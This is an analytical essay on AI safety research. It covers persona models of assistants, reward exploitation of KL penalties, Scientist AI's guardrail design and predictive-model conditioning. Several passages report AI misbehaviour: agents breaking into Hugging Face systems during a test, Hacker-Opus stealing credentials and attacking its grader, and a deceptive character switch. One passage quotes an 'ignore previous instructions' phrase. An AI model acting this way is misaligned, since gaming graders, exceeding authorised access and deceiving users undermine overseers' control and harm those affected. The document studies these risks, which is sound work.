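If the Assistant character explains everything the system does, making the system safe means giving it a good character. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the character does explain everything, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant only while this serves its own purposes.

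An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. The system as a whole still deceives the user, but studying the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal this.

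One experiment provides evidence against the pure operating-system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says they will give it a pleasant maths task if a coin lands heads, or ask it to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The user's text stopped after saying the coin "came up", and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

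The trained model predicts a fair coin much worse than the base model, which gives even odds. When the trained model's two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, its expected log loss is about 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for the base model. Post-training has therefore made the model predict what the Assistant would prefer, even when it isn't writing the Assistant's words. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment doesn't show which.

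One reason to expect characters to remain important is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, as many of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues suggest. Another is that a network can reuse a character who already plans more easily than it can learn to plan from nothing. But AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue wins without human characters to imitate, so reward can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. More reward training gives a language model more opportunity to develop goals in this way.

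The persona selection model may therefore describe earlier assistants better than later ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it could become much less useful as post-training grows. They hadn't noticed it becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

The later Hacker-Opus is harder for the simulator view to explain. If cheating is evidence of a bad character, a model that cheats and steals credentials should also seem bad in other settings, but Hacker-Opus appeared aligned whenever there was no grader. A defender could say that it plays someone who is generally decent but will do anything to pass an exam. That's possible, but if defenders can choose a character to fit each result after seeing it, the view doesn't predict much. It would help if they named the character first and then tested what else the model does.

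### Staying close to the base model

The penalty for moving away from the base model could also serve as a safety measure. If the base model imitates people, and people wouldn't do something terrible, the penalty should make terrible behaviour unlikely. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this protection can fail when the reward maximiser is strong.

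The basic problem is that the penalty measures distance from the base model, not from the people the base model imitates. Suppose a trusted employee would never delete the company's files, but a base model that has learned from the employee is uncertain and assigns this a probability of 1%. A trained model that also deletes the files 1% of the time incurs no penalty, even though its relative entropy measured against the real employee would be infinite.

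A good predictor has to give some probability to unexpected outcomes, especially in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues show how a reward maximiser could take advantage of this, using Solomonoff's predictor as the base model. One of the predictor's programs imitates the employee. Another, slightly longer, imitates the employee until it snows in July, then does whatever gets the most reward. Both programs make the same predictions until that snowfall, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other.

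If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A reward maximiser that switches to the second program's behaviour after the snow incurs a penalty of about 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. The penalty applies only once, because the switch is evidence for the second program, and the predictor then assigns high probability to more of the same behaviour. In the general theorem, the penalty depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the new event, and it doesn't depend on how long the bad behaviour lasts.

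More training data helps very little, because something simple and new will always happen eventually. A large enough penalty would still prevent the switch, but with DeepSeek's β of 0.001, one extra point of reward outweighs the penalty for a relative entropy of up to 1,000 nats.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a base language model. The trained model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the untrained one wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, the trained model received a reward that was higher the more positive the reply sounded. The researchers limited the total relative entropy for the conversation to either 10 or 20 nats, instead of using a penalty.

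With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. The first silences used up most of the limit, but the base model then gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used up very little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons between conversations.

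If a behaviour adds 10 nats of divergence from the base model, the base model would produce it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to upset students with repeated silence even that often. The base model apparently assigned too high a probability to this simple, strange behaviour, which the trained model then learned to use because it was rewarded.

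The result counts against the view that reward training is safe as long as the model stays close to a predictor. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable bad policy exists. The model may never find it, as with rare correct answers in DeepSeek's training. The silent teacher was probably easier to find because staying silent slightly more often already earned slightly more reward. A model that can reason about its reward might not need such small steps, since it could think of the policy before trying it.

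Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the person. When those models disagree, it may have to ask the person for help. If one of the models is correct, an action that the person would never take gets a probability of zero, so the penalty for taking it is infinite. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and limiting a system to what people might do would also limit how far it can surpass them.

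### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

We would expect reward-seekers to study the scorer, but an agent could also do so because it was unsure what the task required, because cybersecurity training had made it a habit to examine every available system, or because it was playing a hacker. The incident has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the agents would have done this after a different kind of training. Their written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what caused their behaviour.

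Qi and colleagues ran an experiment in a simulation based on the incident. Hacker-Opus, a model that had learned to hack rewards in training, stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. The original model, before this training, never carried out an unauthorised attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents.

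This comparison is also weak because Hacker-Opus had a lot of extra reinforcement learning and also cheated a lot during it, and either could have made it more aggressive. A better control would be the same model after equally long training in environments that can't be hacked. Even a perfect experiment on an Anthropic model wouldn't establish what happened in OpenAI's training.

Ordinary safety tests may not settle the question either. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Hacker-Opus also looked fine in most normal evaluations. Højmark and colleagues propose a more direct test in which they give a model contrasting beliefs and measure how its behaviour changes. If the model responds differently to the same user request depending on whether it believes the grader rewards honesty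 or flattery, it is probably trying to satisfy the grader.

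## Scientist AI: a proposal to keep the predictor free of goals

Training a language model with reward or on human text can give it goals that nobody chose. Reward can teach the model to aim for a high score from its grader, and predicting human text teaches it to play characters who want things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, a predictor meant to avoid both problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that its training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

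LawZero wants to prevent what it calls implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect. It divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In its design, a trained predictor provides the intelligence, and ordinary code that people can read determines how its predictions are used.

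### One sentence in the pipeline

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. Measurements, program outputs and proofs become statements of fact. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, and when. For example, "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this on a particular date, but not whether the product is safe.

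The second stage trains the predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, with the Bayesian posterior as its target. Computing the posterior exactly would work like Solomonoff induction, but with causal theories of the world in place of programs. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours theories with short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. Nobody can do the full calculation, so a neural network approximates it. The training loss is zero only if all the network's answers match the posterior.

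Suppose that half of all ladders are safe, and that companies call their ladders safe 95% of the time when they are and 60% of the time when they aren't. If a company calls a ladder safe, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 61%. A measurement then shows the ladder bending too far under a load, which happens with 10% of safe ladders and 80% of unsafe ones. The probability that the ladder is safe falls to about 17%.

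A base model given the company's brochure up to "our ladder is" should assign "safe" a very high probability as the next word, because brochures nearly always say so. Log loss favours this prediction whether or not the ladders are safe, because it measures only how well the model predicts the text. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the company would call the ladder safe separately from the probability that the ladder is safe, so the first can be close to 100% while the second is 17%.

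For this to work, whenever a training record shows someone claiming x, a second trained component, the Explainer, must propose "x is true" as one possible explanation, and the predictor must give that explanation a probability. The Explainer can also propose other hidden causes, such as a weak hinge. People can read these explanations, and averaging over several sets of them can improve the final estimate.

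In the third stage, the outer code, or scaffold, runs a check called the guardrail to decide whether to release the answer. The designers first name a harmful event. The scaffold then uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of this event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both estimates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

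Telling someone that a ladder is probably unsafe shouldn't increase injuries, so the scaffold would release the 17% estimate. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, releasing the number raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.75, and the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

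The complete system still needs a ranking of outcomes, which the harmful event and the threshold provide. People supply this ranking after the predictor has learned about the world, as they do with V-JEPA 2-AC's goal picture, and it does not affect the predictor's weights.

### Will it learn facts or only claims?

Outside mathematics and the sciences, most of the training data would consist of claims. The predictor might therefore learn what people say about ladders, politics or medicine without learning to answer factual questions about them. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the facts as well, because one fact can explain many records. For example, a weak hinge on a ladder can explain a failed test, several complaints and a recall.

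This is plausible when the records come from people who checked for themselves. If a thousand websites copied the same mistake, either the truth of the claim or the copying could explain their agreement. The source and date attached to each record should help to distinguish these explanations, if they show who copied whom.

Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They give requirements for the program that rewrites the sources, but not a working algorithm. It would have to judge what counts as a direct measurement across an enormous amount of text, and they accept that it may make rare errors.

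They claim that an accurate predictor of this kind would retain everything a language model needs to predict text. A user could ask it for the probability of each possible next word in a document, sample a word from the answers, and repeat. This would rebuild a simulator with all its characters. Contextualisation can keep human goals out of the answers to factual questions, but it doesn't stop users from building a system that imitates people.

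### How a predictor could start to steer

A prediction can change what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make sure he's right.

Training could encourage this. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will collapse. If it announces less than 50%, savers stay calm and the bank collapses 10% of the time. If it announces 50% or more, savers rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses 99% of the time. Announcing either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate. But the expected log loss is 0.33 nats for 10% and only 0.06 for 99%, because the outcome is more certain after a panic. Training that scored predictions on what happened after publication would favour causing the panic.

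The same thing can happen without any training on the results. A developer might release two versions of the system and keep the one whose predictions turned out better. The developer would then keep the version that causes panics, even if both had learned only from old data, because choosing between versions by their results is a form of selection for consequences.

Retraining creates a slower feedback loop. Suppose a formula has two equally good explanations, A and B, and people use A 60% of the time. A language model learns this proportion, but its users run it at a temperature of 0.5, so it writes A 69% of the time. If half of all new text comes from the model, the share of A in that text rises to about 65%. Each later model learns from the new text and raises the share further, until the share settles at 75%, although people who write for themselves still choose A 60% of the time.

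The model's predictions change the text that later models learn from, even though the model has no goal of getting anyone to use explanation A. Training strengthens whatever computations predict that text well. If a computation produces explanations that people like to copy, it will help to predict the next batch of text, so retraining will preserve it. In active inference terms, the system then reduces its errors both by fitting its model to the world and by making the world more like its model. Models that learn continuously or read the live web would complete this feedback loop faster.

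A pure simulator may therefore not stay pure once its outputs affect its inputs, which is a good reason to look at the whole cycle of training and use instead of a single training run. The drift towards explanation A required neither planning nor a fixed goal, so it doesn't show that the system will develop either.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues respond with a rule they call consequence invariance. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, once people receive them. The rule covers the loss, the weight updates, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

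Base-model training on a fixed set of texts already nearly meets this rule. It doesn't train the model to write "Dear Sir" just because formal letters are easier to predict. Scientist AI would extend the rule to everything after base training, where developers now add rewards.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention, using the do-operator that Ortega and colleagues used to stop a model from treating its own choices as evidence. A prediction q of event y, given the background information x, is consistent if

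$$q = Q(y \mid x, do(\text{publish } q))$$

where Q is the predictor's estimate. Both 10% and 99% satisfy this equation for the bank. The scaffold must then choose between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. It would publish 10%.

Some questions have no consistent answer. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the announced chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, which reduces the chance to 20%, and otherwise crowd onto it, which raises the chance to 80%. No announced chance can then be accurate. The scaffold could choose the answer with the smallest error, about 50%, which would still be off by 30 points, or it could give no answer.

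The rule also has a formal version, based on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line. If the predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone can't prevent the predictor from steering the marker.

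Left and right are otherwise alike, so a predictor that steers the marker towards +5 has a mirror image that steers it towards −5, and training can't favour one over the other. This symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which looks the same in the mirror. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and that they haven't worked out exactly how the formal rule relates to the informal one.

The proposal deals with retraining by freezing the data before each training run. Anything the predictor causes after that can enter only a later data set, as an ordinary record with its source. This improves on training language models on unlabelled text from the web. For instance, the records could show that the predictor announced 99% on Monday and that savers panicked on Tuesday, so the next predictor could learn that the announcement caused the panic.

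However, this doesn't stop predictions from changing the world between runs, as they did with explanation A. The effects of forecasts can also influence the developer's decisions between runs. For example, if customers dislike the predictor's gloomy forecasts, the developer may redesign the next version to win them back. Preventing such influence throughout the cycle would require discipline from the company as well as a suitable algorithm.

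### The bound on dangerous predictors

A training rule that doesn't favour dangerous predictors could still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a fixed limit, compared with never answering anything. They then prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

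at every step of training. To define R_shell, take all the networks that random initialisation could produce and sort them into narrow bands with nearly the same training loss. Some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within any band.

The values in this table are invented:

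| Dangerous fraction before training (R_shell) | Increase from training (C_bad) | Upper bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1, so no protection |

The proof starts from the dangerous fraction of each band, which is at most R_shell before training. Training multiplies this fraction by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over all bands. The result is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

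R_shell should be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

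Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence produces nearly all of the effect, and errors in a neural network are rarely independent. A predictor that makes the single error of rating emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a thousand made this error, R_shell would be at least 0.001.

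R_shell is also very hard to measure at the low losses trained networks reach, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss that low. Researchers therefore can't just sample low-loss networks at random and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

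They argue that C_bad should be small because training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could concentrate on them only through accidental correlations. Such a correlation could still be strong. For example, networks that plan internally might be better at predicting people and also more likely to develop goals of their own. If training raised the fraction of dangerous planners in a band from one in a million to one in a hundred, C_bad would be at least 10,000, even though training never rewarded danger. They suggest checking whether quantities that drive training, such as the gradients, can be used to predict which networks are dangerous.

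The safety case also depends on the ideal predictor being safe behind the guardrail, and a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the scaffold releases every answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01. If a thousand answers each raise them by almost that much and the effects add up, the total increase is about 10. A risk that started at 1 in 10,000 would then be nearly 70%. A real system would need a limit on its total risk, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work.

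They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior. But we can infer little from this about networks that people could actually train.

### What the proof does not cover

The theorem concerns only danger that comes from the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues list several things it doesn't establish:

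- It doesn't rule out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.
- It doesn't prevent people from using an honest predictor to do harm.
- It measures risk by the ideal posterior, which may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.
- It assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data.
- It doesn't cover questions designed to fool the predictor. They expect some resistance, because "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote those words.
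- It doesn't cover several predictors that interact, or agents built on top of a predictor.
- It only partly deals with knowledge that the network has but can't express in words.

The designers must also define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to avoid the event.

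### Using ordinary predictors with care

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider a less radical approach. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world under given conditions. Users could then choose prompts that make the most likely author of the following text someone helpful and safe, such as a careful human researcher.

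A central worry is that the model may predict the output of another AI. Suppose a prompt asks for a brilliant research paper from the near future, and that AI systems write 10% of all papers by then. Suppose also that one in 100 AI papers is brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 human papers. The probability that an AI wrote a given brilliant paper is then about 92%. If that AI might be deceptive, an accurate predictor has to write what a deceptive AI would write. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the imitation will be more convincing.

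Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for work that humans could plausibly have done, and describing circumstances in which advanced AI is unlikely. Both precautions limit what users can ask for. They also work only if the model predicts as though the described circumstances were real, and a model that is good at detecting prompts written for models like it may not.

Scientist AI handles this case better in one respect. It can record that an author made a claim and then estimate whether the claim is true, so it doesn't have to continue a deceptive author's text. If the evidence points to a malicious AI, the predictor should also predict more harm, which makes the guardrail stricter.

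But a predictor that outputs only probabilities can't write a research paper, so another system has to. LawZero describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. If the generator is an ordinary language model, it could still produce the paper a deceptive AI would write, and safety would depend on the estimator detecting what is wrong with it. Hubinger and colleagues' approach has a practical advantage because the predictors it uses already exist.

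### Would goal-directed agents win anyway?

A predictor that only answers questions might perform worse than agents that run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. If so, companies would build the agents, and a safe predictor would make little difference.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the complete system can do all these things, as long as the predictor doesn't learn from their effects. The scaffold can search databases, run code and pass the results to the predictor as extra information. A trained component may even choose which tools to use, provided it is judged by how much it improves prediction, not by some effect on the world.

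The design still leaves room for learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved by finding lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers to fixed questions. The Explainer could probably learn in a similar way, from whether its explanations improve predictions of fixed data. But the design gives up fast learning from experience in the world, which Silver and Sutton expect to drive further progress. An agent can adjust after each experiment, while Scientist AI's predictor would not learn from the results until its next training run on a new data set.

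The guardrail also takes time, since each action needs at least two estimates of harm, and more if the Explainer is involved. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio's view that it must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of the predictor, it doesn't show that the predictor could keep up with agents trained on reward.

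Moving agency into the scaffold lets people read the goal in the code, which they can't do with a network's weights. The scaffold can also use an untrusted agent to propose actions and the predictor to check them. A predictor with no goals has no reason to protect the agent, unlike a monitor with a goal the agent could help it achieve. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor would estimate whether the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the outer code would compare these risks with set limits.

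But some of the danger does move to the scaffold along with the agency. Suppose the scaffold looks for the most profitable of 10,000 plans, 100 of which would cause serious harm, and the guardrail has a 99% chance of catching each harmful plan. If its misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If harmful plans tend to be profitable, as fraud often is, the scaffold may well choose that one.

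This failure can happen even if the predictor isn't dangerous. The guardrail made an ordinary mistake, and the search found it, just as a planner tends to find the errors in its world model. The bound depends on the assumption that serious harm requires many coordinated errors by the predictor, but here the coordination comes from the scaffold. The instruction to maximise profit is short and readable, but people can't tell from it which plan the search will choose.

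Bengio and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that a useful system needs a goal-directed predictor, but not yet to the claim that a useful system will be dangerous. They leave the design of safe agents for future work. Lu and Bengio would combine the predictor with limits on tools and permissions, independent checks, monitoring that the agent can't see, and human approval for important decisions.

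### From proposal to product

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, so its claims about accuracy and safety are still theoretical. In the July article *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

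The full design calls for training a predictor from scratch on contextualised data, because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people. As a cheaper first experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data and checking whether it becomes more accurate and safer. A good result would support the new data format and training objective, but the model might keep goals from its earlier training. The most useful test of the guardrail would be to let a capable agent search for harmful plans that the guardrail approves, and to compare the number it finds with the number it can get past an ordinary language model doing the same job.
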